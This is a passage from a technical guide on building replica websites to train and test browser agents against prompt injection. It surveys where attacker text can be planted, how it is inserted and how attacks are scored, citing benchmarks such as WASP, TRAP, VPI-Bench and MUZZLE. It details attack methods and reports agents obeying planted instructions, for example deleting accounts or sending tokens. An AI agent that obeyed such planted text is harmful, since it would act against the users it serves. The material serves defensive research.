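| Repaired sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for partial progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

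The first gain on WebArena is within the margin of error, and much of the remaining gain comes from the partial rewards rather than the repairs alone. Those rewards depend on reliable stored data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The model was tiny, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and it chose from a list of valid actions. A browser agent built on a large language model may gain less from clean sites or recover more easily from broken ones. None of these tests included planted attacks.

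VeriEnv's results suggest the same for language models. Chae and colleagues trained two small models on only the runs that passed the checking programs. On a reduced version of WebArena, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and Llama-3.2-3B's from 3.0% to 12.7%. They did not train on unrepaired copies for comparison, so the results support the method as a whole but provide little evidence about the value of repair.

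### Resetting to the same bytes

When a site passes its checks, the WebHarbor team freezes the site's database as a starting file. Each episode runs in its own isolated container, which copies this file into a live database for the agent to work on, leaving the original unchanged. Before the agent begins, the system also saves a snapshot that only the administrator account can open, so the agent cannot alter the evidence used for scoring.

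To test the reset, the team compares the live database with the starting file byte by byte. This is stricter than comparing records, and it doesn't depend on what the tables mean, so one test works for all 153 sites. However, the test can fail even when no record has changed, because the code that fills the database when the site starts can save an empty change, which makes SQLite update its internal bookkeeping. The team therefore requires this code to check whether the data already exist and, if they do, to stop before writing anything.

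The site must also save changes, since a site that stores nothing would pass the reset test. To test this, the developer changes something through the page, restarts the server without resetting it, and checks that the change is still there.

The graduate students judged only 76% of VeriEnv's checking programs correct. The most common problem was that resets refilled the database with newly randomized data, so the expected answer belonged to the previous version of the site. Agents then always fail a task they previously solved. Running the checking program again after a reset reveals the mismatch. Dates cause similar trouble because "next Friday" moves each week, so the WebHarbor team fixes a reference date for tasks that depend on one.

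Leftover changes are particularly damaging when the developer plants attacks. Suppose one agent obeys an injection and changes the delivery address, and the reset doesn't undo the change. The next episode starts with the attacker's address already on the account. If the next agent also obeys the injection, it enters the same address again. Comparing the database before and after the episode then shows no change, so the successful attack is recorded as a failure.

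Some of the state may be stored outside the site's database. Cookies and stored page data are kept in the browser, so WebHarbor's tests open a fresh browser session for each task. *Mage-VL-Cowork* combines its extended WebHarbor copies with desktop programs in tasks such as copying records from a website into a spreadsheet. For these tasks, the developer has to restore the desktop files as well as the website.

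### Writing verifiers for the user's task

A verifier should check that the agent did what the user asked and changed nothing else. WebHarbor's reviewers write one for each task. Depending on the task, the verifier checks the agent's answer, the pages it visited, the final state of the browser and how the database changed during the run. For the lamp task, it should find one new row in the customer's cart with the right lamp. If it also finds a change to an unrelated table, row or field, the run fails. A task that only looks something up must leave the stored data unchanged.

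This rule makes the ordinary verifier useful against injection, because an agent that buys the right lamp but also redirects the customer's orders fails the task. The verifier can't determine whether the attacker got exactly what they wanted, which requires a separate check.

A strict verifier can reject valid solutions. The agent might word the answer differently, take a route the reviewer did not expect, or cause the site to record something harmless, such as a list of recently viewed products. For comparison, the WebHarbor team also uses an AI agent as a judge, which reads the whole run and can inspect the database and the site's code. The judge often passed more runs than the verifier did. For GPT-4.1, the verifiers passed 26.4% of the test tasks and the judge passed 37.9%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 86.7% and 95.4%. The gap alone doesn't show which was wrong, because the judge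 may be too lenient. The team acknowledges that both can miss valid solutions or subtle failures.

To build the test set, the team ran the 1,230 candidate tasks through five models, kept only those on which verifier and judge agreed in most runs, and then took two from each site, for a total of 306. They describe no such filter for the 2,288 training tasks, and they did not use those tasks' verifiers to set the reward in their own training run. A developer who wants to use verifiers as the training reward should probably filter the training tasks the same way.

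The judge can also label a run as a task error, but only when it finds a concrete fault in the site that makes the task impossible. This separates broken tasks from agent failures and gives the developer a list of sites to repair.

Verifiers can also be too lenient. One VeriEnv task asks how many results remain after filtering a pet adoption site to cats, and the verifier checks only that the answer contains "2", so an agent that replies "12" would pass. A verifier should require an exact match or at least compare the whole number. Chae and colleagues still prefer programs to model judges. In a comparison with an earlier method, they describe a model judge that accepted a run because the answer looked relevant, although the agent had never reached the intended recipe.

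### Network, addresses and brands

A developer who plans to run attacks on the replicas should disconnect them from the internet before training starts. An agent in training will sometimes obey a planted instruction to send data to an outside address, and that request must not leave the machine. Chae and colleagues run all their sites in a sandbox with external network access disabled. Disconnecting the replicas also reveals any font or script that they still load from the original site. If the connection stayed open, a replica could change in the middle of training because the original site's owner moved a file.

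WebHarbor gives each site its own port on the local machine and sends its agent the current address with every screenshot, so the agent sees a local address where a customer would see the shop's domain name. This matters for injection because the domain helps an agent tell the shop's own pages from someone else's. An agent might also learn that a local address means it is in training.

A developer can route the real domain name to the local server by adding an entry to the machine's hosts file. The browser also has to trust a locally made certificate, or HTTPS pages will not load. The developer should block outside traffic before adding the entries, because a missing entry on a connected machine would send the agent to the real site.

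The alternative is to rename the brand and give the shop an invented domain. This also better tests whether the model reads the page, because it may remember facts about a famous shop from its training data. The new name has to appear everywhere, including logos, page text, confirmation messages and the verifiers' expected answers. If one image still shows the old logo, the agent has a reason to distrust a page that is supposed to be legitimate.

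### Rights in copied designs and images

Renaming a replica removes the trademark from view, but the copied photographs and page designs remain. The WebHarbor team acknowledges that designs, trademarks and images may belong to third parties. They intend the sites for research, not commercial copies, and ask anyone who reuses them to respect the licences. This is a practical concern for anyone who republishes the suite, which includes about 202,000 image files. Chae and colleagues are more cautious and advise developers to clone only sites they have permission to copy, or to use their own templates. They got their photographs from Unsplash, a library of free images.

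Neither statement settles the legal question, which depends on the country, the material and whether the developer publishes the copy. A company should get legal advice about both private copies for internal training and copies it offers for public download.

If the developer plants an attack under a username copied from the site's reviews or forum posts, a real person appears to have written it. Attackers in the replica should have invented accounts.

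### Acceptance checklist

A site is ready for training when it passes all of the following checks. Someone other than its builder should carry them out.

1. Disconnect the network and open every page. All images should load, and no page should request anything from outside.
2. Follow every link and use every button, filter and form. Each should lead somewhere or change something.
3. Complete every user task in the browser from the starting state, without using the database or the programming interface.
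4. Carry out every planned attacker goal in the browser as well, and confirm that the database records it.
5. Run the natural search for each task. It should return at least six items, of which no more than half satisfy all the conditions, and the results page should not reveal the answer.
6. Compare prices, ratings and stock on the list page, the product page and the order history.
7. Change some data, reset the site and compare the database with the starting file byte by byte. Then change some data again, restart without a reset, and confirm that the change is still there.
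8. Give each verifier four runs: a correct one, a correct one by another route, one that does nothing, and one that completes the task but also changes an unrelated record. It should pass the first two and fail the others.
9. Run each task several times with a strong model and a weak one. Inspect any task that the strong model never completes or that the weak model always completes in a few steps.
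10. Repeat the verifier checks after several resets and with the system clock set to a later date.
11. Record the source and licence of every image, and check that no planted text appears under a real person's name.

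## Where attacker text can sit on a page

To attack a finished replica, a developer first decides where to plant the text. In the lamp shop, it could sit in a customer's review, in the seller's description, in an advert beside the product, or in a part of the page's code that visitors never see. Each of these is an injection surface, a place on a page or in its code where an attacker's text can reach the agent. Before using a surface, the developer should ask who could write there on a real shop, because an agent gains little from practising against attacks that no outsider could carry out. The developer should also check that the agent's view of the page includes the surface. Otherwise the agent passes the test without seeing the attack.

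### Four kinds of writer

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls attacks like the one in the lamp review cross-site prompting. The attacker plants instructions on an honest site, and another person's agent reads them and misuses the site's features, such as its messages or account settings. The name comes from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code onto an honest site and visitors' browsers run it. Sites prevent cross-site scripting by removing code from whatever users post, but this filter doesn't catch planted instructions because they are ordinary language.

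Villa and Tan sort a page's content by who wrote it. The site's developer writes the menus and buttons, and users write reviews and comments. Hosted parties, such as marketplace sellers, write listings, and external parties supply adverts and embedded social media posts. Villa and Tan trust the developer's content and assume an attacker may have written any of the rest. They exclude intruders who can run their own code on the site and count such attacks as ordinary cross-site scripting.

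To find out how this content mixes on real pages, the researchers took one page from each of 2,832 popular domains and an equal number of pages from the recorded tasks in Mind2Web. They had a language model label who wrote each element. It labeled 90,408 elements as coming from users, hosted parties or external parties, about 23 per page in the task recordings and 9 per page on the popular domains. These counts are estimates, since the researchers tuned the model's instructions against pages they had checked by hand. The counts still suggest that an agent doing tasks encounters more text from these sources than a count of typical pages would imply.

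Villa and Tan also found that only 1,086 of the elements with strangers' text, or 1.2%, contained something the agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases, the developer had marked the boundary in advance, for example with the heading "Reviews" or an element class named "review-card". A replica should keep such marks, because an agent can learn from them where strangers' text begins. But if a generator gives every stranger's text the same class name, the agent may learn to distrust that name and do worse on sites that use another.

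### What any visitor can write

The least powerful attacker has an ordinary account, or just an email address, and where they can write depends on the kind of site. On a shopping site, a customer can usually write a review, its headline and the display name above it. Some shops also accept product questions and customer photos. An agent that works for the shop's owner instead of a customer reads other text from strangers in the administration pages, such as delivery notes, return requests and customer names.

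On a forum, attackers can put text in post titles, posts, replies, user names and profile descriptions. On a code host, they can write issue titles, issue descriptions and comments, and they can propose code changes, which include commit messages and branch names. An agent that opens someone else's repository also reads its documentation and code comments. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* cites a 2025 demonstration against OpenAI's publicly released browser agent, Operator, in which the researcher Johann Rehberger planted an instruction in a GitHub issue. The agent went to a page he controlled, which collected the user's private data.

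Anyone who can edit a wiki can put text in its articles, captions, discussion pages and the short notes that explain each edit. On Wikipedia, volunteers and automated tools remove much vandalism quickly, so a planted sentence may not last long. Fewer people watch a company's internal wiki, but an attacker needs access to it first. We have less evidence about wikis than about other sites because none of the benchmarks discussed here includes attacks planted on one.

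In mail, calendar and chat services, the attacker can choose the victim. A stranger can send a message with any subject, body, sender name and attachment name, or a calendar invitation with any title, place and description. The attacker can also comment on a shared document if the link is open to outsiders.

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 306 page variants for *VPI-Bench*, each with one planted instruction, and hosted them online so that agents could use them in real time. The pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a mail service and Messenger. On the mail and chat pages, which make up 22.5% of the set, the instruction arrives as a message. The researchers tested six models in Browser Use, an open-source program that connects a model to a browser. The diversion rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent starts to follow the planted instruction, was 42% to 57% on mail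 and 23% to 87% on chat. The newest model tested was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so current models may do better.

The user's request affected the result more than the message's position did. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro started on the attacker's task in 96.7% of runs when Cao and colleagues asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.7% when they asked it to summarise them. They suggest that an instruction to send something fits naturally into a task that already involves sending. Moving the malicious email from the top of the inbox to the bottom made one Claude model more vulnerable and another less. Developers should therefore plant the same text under several user requests, because an agent that ignores it during one task may follow it during another.

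### Finding the places an agent reads

Developers who choose by hand where to plant attacker text may pick a field that the agent never opens. *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, automates the choice. It uses The Zoo, a group of open-source sites that run together offline and reset to a fixed starting state.

MUZZLE first runs the agent on the user's harmless task and records the elements it uses. A language model then proposes places for the attack and ranks them by how visible they are to the agent, what kind of account an attacker would need, and how much text would fit before being cut off. MUZZLE posts a harmless placeholder in the top-ranked place, runs the agent again, and finds the first step at which the placeholder enters the model's input. It then writes attack text for that position. If the model ignores the text, MUZZLE tries new wording. If the text never reaches the model,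 MUZZLE moves to the next place on the list.

On a code host, a forum and a classifieds site, the system proposed placing attacks in titles, main texts and replies. Replies worked best on all three. New forum posts were pushed down the busy feed before the agent saw them, and on the code host, a comment on an existing issue attracted less attention than a new issue would. The attacks by Syros and colleagues reached the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for those of WASP, an earlier benchmark that uses fixed wording in hand-picked places. The two sets of attacks differ in both wording and placement, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of placement alone.

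The agents in these experiments ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, which are older models, and most results rest on five runs per goal. The search reads the traffic between the agent and its model, so an attacker would need their own copy of the agent to run the search. Planting the resulting text takes only an ordinary account, but in the tests the system wrote it straight into the site's stored data instead of submitting it through the form an attacker would use.

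TRAP provides a more controlled test of placement. It uses six sites from the REAL collection, copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. TRAP pairs 18 ordinary tasks with 35 planted texts, for 630 combinations per model. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link that leads to the attacker's site.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
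|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May | 67% | 43% |

The average was 25%. Llama's figure is probably low because it could rarely complete even the ordinary tasks. In 639 of the 3,780 runs, the agent reached the 35-step limit after encountering the planted text. These runs may count as failed attacks, but the agent didn't complete the user's task either.

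TRAP tested planted text in different places on a copy of LinkedIn while an agent checked whether a job candidate could work in the EU. Across three open-weight models, the attack succeeded 4% of the time in a random post in the feed, 9% in the candidate's own post, 29% in the recommendations on the profile and 52% in the "About" section. When the request told the agent to look in the "About" section, the rate there rose to 59% and the other three fell. The agent was most vulnerable where it expected to find the answer. TRAP generally plants text by replacing what was there, so the answer may have been missing, which would have given the agent more reason to follow a link. Planted text is probably less effective when the page still shows the answer, such as a review added to a page that still shows the price.

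In a paired test on the mail replica, the same 35 attack texts succeeded far more often with a button than with a link. The rates were 46% and 6% for both GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 66% and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On two other tasks, changing up to a fifth of the wording to mention what the user wanted, such as the meeting details, raised successes from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs on the calendar and from 14 to 35 on the food delivery site.

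The button result may not apply to most sites, because few let a stranger put a working button in a review or a calendar entry. A mail sender can style a link to look like a button, but the agents in TRAP read the accessibility tree, where a styled link normally still appears as a link. Developers should first check what the original site lets ordinary users post. If users can't post buttons, the figures for links are the ones to use. Length limits also matter, because the planted texts in TRAP average 787 characters, which would fit in a review but not in most display names.

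### Sellers, advertisers and embedded content

Sellers can put text in more parts of a product page than reviewers can. They write the title, description and specifications, and they can put words inside the photographs they upload. They also have a legitimate interest in persuading customers, so a description that calls a lamp the best on the market is advertising rather than an attack, even if it sways the agent. Villa and Tan make a similar distinction for fake reviews, which they call a problem for the site's moderators. Training that penalizes an agent for believing any product description will leave it unable to shop, so a developer should handle misleading sales claims separately. The planted seller text should ask for something outside the user's request, such as a change of address.

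Adverts and embedded posts, maps or videos usually sit in a frame, a separate page inside the page. The browser stops code in the frame from accessing the surrounding page. But an agent may receive both pages in one view, and this barrier doesn't stop the model from following instructions in the advert.

Most experiments on adverts use pop-ups. In VPI-Bench, the Amazon, Booking.com and BBC pages are real screenshots with a pop-up on top. Each of the six models run in Browser Use started the attacker's task in at least 94% of runs on these pages. Villa and Tan tested pop-ups on WebArena's sites with GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model. Without their defence, the agent interacted with the pop-up in 64% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording. The same agent started on an attacker's goal from WASP, which limits the attacker to what an ordinary user can post, in only 1 of 42 runs. The goals differ,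 since clicking a pop-up is easier than changing account settings, but the size of the gap suggests that pop-ups are a far stronger attack than ordinary posts.

Pop-ups don't always work so well. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 2.5% to 34.5% for pop-ups against five small open-weight models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent clicked a particular banner, which is a stricter test than starting on the attacker's task. Differences in the model, the wording and the definition of success probably explain much of the spread. A developer comparing surfaces has to keep these constant.

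It's unclear who could place pop-ups containing attacker text. Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need to hack the site, because sellers control their own shop pages on Amazon. That argument supports planting text in a listing, but a seller normally can't open a pop-up over the page. Advertisers can on some sites, but on others the advert has to stay in its frame. Training only on pop-ups would therefore prepare the model for a strong attack that many sites don't allow, and give it no practice with text planted in listings.

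### What an owner or intruder can write

Someone who controls a site can put text anywhere in its code. Zhang and colleagues, who built the BrowseSafe detector, use five hidden places:

- HTML comments, which are developers' notes in the code
- data attributes, which hold information for the page's scripts
- text that the page's styling hides
- form fields that visitors don't see
- attributes meant to describe an element, such as labels for screen readers

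The owner can also write the page's title and summary for search engines, open pop-ups and add entire forms. On most sites, a reviewer can do none of this, because the site removes code and styling from reviews. But many forums and code hosts accept Markdown, a simple formatting language that lets users attach a written description to an image. The description goes into the accessibility tree, which screen readers use, without appearing on the page. The site normally removes HTML comments from these posts before sending the page to other visitors.

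Two earlier attacks use places that visitors don't see. The Environmental Injection Attack (EIA) adds elements that resemble legitimate ones, such as a second copy of a form field, so that the agent uses the attacker's version and gives away private information. AdvAgent trains a language model to write instructions for selected HTML fields, using feedback on which instructions redirect the agent. Syros and colleagues point out that AdvAgent works on saved copies of pages, where only the agent's next action can be observed. To train against either attack, a developer can add the same fields to a working replica and let the episode continue.

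The attack by Wang and colleagues, which they later renamed WebInject, alters the page's pixels instead of adding text. A script on the page reads the colours the browser has drawn, changes each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, and draws the result over the page. The real buttons stay on top, fully transparent, so they still work. To a person, the page looks almost the same.

The attacker looks for changes δ to a picture *I* that make the model choose a particular action *a*\*, such as a click at a certain point. Formally, the attacker minimizes the sum of −log P(*a*\* | *p*, *S*(*I* + δ), *h*) over likely user requests *p* and made-up action histories *h*, where *S* converts the drawn page to a screenshot and no entry of δ may exceed 16/255 in either direction. An algorithm adjusts δ in small steps, each of which makes *a*\* more likely. *S* is difficult to handle because each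 type of monitor shifts colours in its own way and the shift has no usable gradient, so Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate *S*.

In tests on 212 real and 500 generated pages, the attack succeeded in 96% to 98% of cases against the five open-weight models. An older method that ignored the monitor's colour shift never succeeded. The attacker needs the model's weights, and the researchers did not test closed models. If a developer runs the replica's browser on a server with different colour settings from those the attack assumes, the attack may fail for that reason alone, and the model will appear more robust than it is.

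### Does an owner need an injection?

An attacker who owns the lamp shop can already take the customer's money, record the card number and send the lamp to another address, so it's hard to see what they would gain from giving the agent instructions. Villa and Tan exclude attackers who run code on the trusted site, and Wang and colleagues concede that their attacker may not be realistic for highly trusted sites such as Amazon.

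However, a site's owner controls only that site. Browsers prevent a shop's page from reading the customer's mail in another tab, but the agent can open both. The attack on Comet described earlier used this to get from a web page to the user's email. Syros and colleagues produced similar results offline. A reply on the classifieds site led the agent to delete a table from a separate database service in 2 of 5 runs. In another test, a comment on the code host led it to delete the user's forum account in 1 of 5. In both cases, the agent used stored credentials to log in to a site unrelated to the request. The attacker in these tests was an ordinary user, but a site's owner could plant the same text.

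The agent may also have access to information that no website can read directly. In VPI-Bench, about 72% of the cases involve an agent that controls the whole computer, and some of the planted instructions ask it to find a file with bank details.

An attacker who can change a page's text can't always change its code. For example, someone who steals an editor's password may be able to change articles but not add scripts. A link in a review can also take the agent to a malicious site that the user never chose, which is why TRAP counts the click itself as a successful attack. On that site, the attacker controls everything the agent reads.

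The objection holds when the attacker's goal lies entirely within their own site. An attacker who runs a shop gains nothing from a duplicate card field if the real one already sends them the card number, unless the duplicate draws out information that the real form doesn't request. Clicks on adverts are another exception, because the shop's scripts can't click inside another company's frame, but the agent can. Wang and colleagues mention such click fraud as a possible use of their attack.

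Developers who use hidden elements, or other parts of a page that only the site's owner can edit, should therefore choose attack goals outside the attacker's site, such as sending a message from the user's mail account. This requires at least two replicas in the same browser session, with the user logged in to both. A single shop with a hidden instruction to change the delivery address tests whether the agent obeys hidden text, but it isn't a realistic attack by the shop's owner.

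### Text in a link's address

Anyone who can post a link can also put words in its address, for example in a long string after the domain name. The visible link text might be "assembly instructions" while the address contains a message to the agent. Zhang and colleagues include this among their attack types, and their detection models caught it relatively easily, with an average balanced accuracy of 84.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of harmless pages it lets through, so random guessing scores about 50%.

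An attacker can put text in a link's address. An agent that reads raw HTML receives the address when it opens the page, while an agent that works from screenshots normally doesn't see it until it clicks the link. The address of the new page may then reach the model as text, whatever view the agent uses. In TRAP, for example, every observation lists the addresses of all open tabs. Many replicas don't reproduce this attack because they run offline and the link leads to an error. The developer can fix this by serving the attacker's domain from the same machine as the replica.

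### Which views carry the text

When the page's styling switches an element off completely, the browser leaves it out of both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, though it stays in the HTML. White text on a white background is missing only from the screenshot, because the browser ignores colour when it builds the tree. Words inside a photograph appear only in the screenshot.

For the lamp's product page, the main cases are as follows.

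| Planted text | Who could write it | HTML | Plain text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a review | Any customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Once the agent scrolls to it |
| Words printed in the lamp's photograph | Seller | No | No | No | Yes |
| Written description of the photograph | Seller | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Only if the image fails to load |
| White text on white | Owner, or a seller if the shop keeps their styling | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
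| Element that the styling switches off | Owner | Yes | Depends on the extraction tool | No | No |
| HTML comment or data attribute | Owner | Yes | No | No | No |
| Screen-reader label on "Add to Cart" | Owner | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Advert in a frame | Advertiser | Only the frame's address | Often not | Depends on the tool | Yes |
| Words in a link's address | Anyone who can post a link | Yes | No | Sometimes | Only if the page prints the address |

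The screen-reader label is particularly deceptive because it replaces the button's visible text in the accessibility tree. A customer watching the agent sees "Add to Cart", while the agent receives whatever the label contains. An agent that gets both the tree and a screenshot could notice the mismatch, and training could reward it for doing so. The developer can create examples by changing the label on an otherwise normal replica.

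Cao and colleagues note that attacks hidden in a page's code have no effect on agents that work only from screenshots. They therefore used text that appears both on the screen and in the HTML, so that one set of pages could test both kinds of agent. TRAP's planted text was also visible, which probably explains why the agent's view of the page made so little difference there. That view could still matter for hidden text.

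The agent's own software may remove more text, since many agents shorten long pages, drop elements that aren't visible or cut the text at a fixed length. A review at the bottom of a long page can disappear at this stage even though the browser displayed it correctly. Defences can also remove text. Villa and Tan's, for example, deletes strangers' text from the agent's view when the user's task doesn't need it.

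The simplest check is to put a harmless, unusual word in the surface, run the agent up to that page and search the exact input the model received. For screenshots, someone has to look at the image. MUZZLE's placeholder automates this check. The developer should repeat it whenever the agent's software changes, because an update that trims pages differently can remove a surface without any error message. Runs where the text never reached the model shouldn't count as successful resistance.

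### Hidden text against rewritten text

Zhang and colleagues compared hidden and visible placements directly, though they tested detectors rather than agents. Their benchmark contains 14,719 HTML pages, with text from real websites and layouts from eight templates. Besides the five hidden places, they used five visible ones: paragraphs, list items, footers, table cells and block quotations. They tested how well more than 20 detection models could separate malicious pages from harmless ones. Attacks in comments, data attributes and hidden form fields were the easiest to catch, and attacks in footers and table cells were the hardest. But only a few samples had attacks in footers or table cells, and the researchers warn that those results are probably not significant.

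A larger problem with the comparison between hidden and visible text is that wording changes along with placement. The benchmark inserts a prepared instruction in the hidden places, but in the visible ones a language model rewrites part of the page so that the attack fits the page's subject and style. Wording has an effect of its own, since average accuracy was 84.9% on attacks with direct commands and 74.6% on attacks disguised as ordinary content. A hidden comment written to match the page might be harder to catch than these results suggest.

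The detectors also received the full HTML, so they could see text hidden anywhere in it. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree never sees HTML comments, so it needs no training to resist attacks placed there. Most of its training time should go to attacks in visible text and screen-reader labels.

Real pages also use hidden elements for harmless purposes, such as security codes in forms and extra descriptions for blind visitors. Zhang and colleagues included such elements among the harmless lookalikes in their test pages. Average accuracy was 90.2% on pages without lookalikes and 81.2% on pages with three. If the only hidden text in a replica is malicious, the agent can learn to reject all hidden text and may then ignore a label it needs. The clean version of each page should therefore contain hidden elements too.

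Zhang and colleagues also trained several versions of their own detector, leaving out different parts of the training data. With nothing left out, its F1 score, which combines how many attacks it catches with how often its alarms are correct, was 0.905. The score was 0.935 on websites it had not seen, 0.863 on new types of attack, and 0.788 on new placements. An agent may generalize differently from a detector, but the result is a reason for developers to spread planted text over many surfaces and keep a few of them out of training entirely, so they can test the model on surfaces where it was never trained on attacks.

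## Planting an injection and scoring the episode

After choosing the lamp's reviews as the injection surface, the developer can plant the malicious sentence by posting it through the shop's review form, writing it into the database, or altering the page, either in transit or inside the browser. The agent may see the same words each time, but the four methods simulate different attackers and leave the rest of the site in different states, so a result from one may not hold for another.

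### Getting the text onto the page

Posting the injection through the shop's review form most closely imitates a hostile customer. The developer registers an account for the attacker, logs in and submits the review. If the text passes the shop's length limit and filters, a stranger could have posted it on any shop with the same rules. This method is slow because each posting takes several page loads and may need approval. If the text doesn't change between episodes, the developer can post it once and save the resulting database as a second starting file, so that preparing an attacked episode takes no longer than preparing a clean one.

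Writing straight into the database suits text that changes from episode to episode. *Conartist* (2026), which automatically attacks computer-use agents, uses this method and matches each kind of write to something a real attacker could do. Adding a review to a hotel listing stands for posting one, and adding an email to the mailbox stands for sending one. After adding an email, it also rebuilds the inbox index, since a message missing from the index might never appear in the inbox. A shop has similar secondary records, such as the review count, average rating and search index.

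The developer should test the pairing by submitting the longest planted text through the real form at least once. If the form rejects it, the database write simulates only an intruder with access to the shop's records.

Instead of changing the database, the developer can run a proxy, a small program between the server and the browser that inserts the review as the page passes through. On a real site, normally only the owner, an intruder on the server, or a company that delivers the site's pages could change a page this way, because encryption keeps other people on the network from altering it. A proxy can still imitate a customer's review if the developer inserts only what the review form would accept and copies the shop's formatting by hand. Proxies are most useful for recorded sites, which have no database.

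The remaining method is to run a script that adds the review to the DOM after the page has loaded, which is how the training method DMAST plants text. One such edit can appear in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. On a real site, the owner could do this, and so could anyone else whose code runs on the page, such as an advertiser whose ad isn't confined to a frame or the maker of a malicious browser extension. A script can also wait, for example until the agent reaches the checkout. In *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the automated attacker can vary when the planted content appears.

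The table compares what happens on the site after planting.

| Method | Where the review appears | How to remove it | What an agent could learn to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's form | On every page that shows reviews | Restore the database | A new account with a single post; always the newest review |
| Database write | On every page that shows reviews, if the secondary records match | Restore the database and rebuild the search index | A review count that is off by one; text longer than the form allows |
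| Proxy | Only on pages that the proxy's rule covers | Turn off the rule and clear the browser's cache | A review missing from its author's profile; an error when the agent tries to report it |
| Script in the browser | On the current page until it reloads, unless the script runs again | Turn off the script and open a new browser session | Text that appears a moment late; an element without the site's usual class names |

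These traces matter most in training. If every attacked page contains a review from a one-post account and no clean page does, the agent can earn its reward by distrusting new accounts, and it will then ignore honest first-time reviewers on a live shopping site. As with hidden text, the clean page needs a harmless counterpart. In this case, that is a review of similar length in the same position, planted by the same method under an account from the same pool.

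The developer should reset the site, plant the review, and then take the verifier's "before" snapshot. If the snapshot comes first, the verifier counts the review as an unrelated change and fails every attacked run.

### Checks on the planted text

The developer should first check from the customer's account that the page displays the injected text. Some sites show unapproved posts only to their authors, so a check from the attacker's account can pass even when the agent would not see the text.

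The next check is whether the planted text reached the model in a given run. The placeholder test shows that a surface works in general, but the agent may buy a lamp without opening the reviews. The developer should save the model's exact input at every step, search it for the planted text and record the step at which the text first appears.

Another approach is to guarantee that the agent sees the injection. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) studies attacks in which the agent OpenClaw must first save poisoned content in its long-term files and later act on it. For attacks where the agent didn't always save the content, the researchers wrote it into the files before the session began, then measured how often the agent took the harmful action. In the lamp shop, starting the agent on the review page also guarantees exposure. This method measures how readily the agent follows the injection, but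 not how often a real attack would reach it.

Finally, the user's task must still be possible. A planted review may have replaced the one that mentions the dimmer, or a pop-up without a working close button may cover "Add to Cart". The developer can check by taking a successful run on the clean page and repeating its actions on the attacked page. The replay should identify buttons by name, because an extra review can move a button away from its old screen coordinates. If the replay fails, the fault is in the planting, and the developer can't use the run to judge the agent.

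### Scoring the attacker's goal

An attacker's goal has to be something the agent can do in the replica and a program can check afterwards. "Replace the delivery address with this one" meets both requirements if the address form works and the verifier checks for exactly that address, unlike "Cheat the customer", which meets neither.

Huang and colleagues built nine resettable websites with 326 attacker goals. They score each attacked run with three programs, one each for the user's task, the attacker's goal, and whether harm that appeared earlier in the run has gone by the end. The program for the attacker's goal must return false before each run. This catches addresses left over from an earlier episode, which would otherwise count as new successes.

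One scoring rule counts an attack as successful only if its effect is still there when the run ends. Under this rule, an attack that gets the agent to change the delivery address fails if the agent becomes suspicious and changes it back. That is reasonable if nobody used the address in the meantime. But if the agent placed an order before changing it back, the order will still go to the attacker, and a message sent to a stranger can't be unsent. The developer should decide for each attack goal whether a temporary change counts as harm, and should check the order history as well as the final address.

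Theft of information may leave no trace in the shop's database. To detect it, the developer runs a stand-in for the attacker's website on the same machine and reads its server log after the run. Each episode should use a different made-up secret, such as an order number, so that a match in the log can only come from that episode.

Diversion is harder to score because an agent can start to follow an instruction without changing any stored data. In the lamp task, a program can look for an action that only the attacker needs, such as opening the address form. This check fails when the user's task also involves the form. Huang and colleagues record whether the agent clicks the planted button or link, which is exact but misses an agent that obeys in some other way. Many researchers instead have a second model read the run and judge it.

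The choice of scorer can noticeably change the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark covering 19 models, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4% of the same runs. As with WebHarbor's verifiers and judge, the gap alone doesn't show which was wrong, so a developer should label a sample of runs by hand and then use one method throughout.

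It's also worth recording whether the agent told the user about the suspicious content. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a reviewer read the transcripts of all 1,200 runs and noted whether the agent's final answer mentioned it. If the lamp agent changes the address and reports only that the lamp is in the cart, the customer has no reason to check the account page.

### WASP

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) applies these principles to VisualWebArena's copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker has an ordinary account and can open issues and write comments on GitLab, or write posts and comments on the forum. They can't change the layout, open pop-ups or edit other people's comments.

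The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum. On GitLab they include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner, and creating an access token and sending it to the attacker's website. On the forum they include changing the account's email address, deleting the user's post and sending someone a message that promotes a dubious credit company. The researchers wrote the goals by hand and confirmed that each was achievable on the copied sites.

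Each site has two user tasks, which the researchers deliberately kept easy. On GitLab the agent comments on an issue or gives it a thumbs-up, and on the forum it comments on a post or upvotes it. The agent starts by opening the page that contains the attack, so it is almost certain to be exposed.

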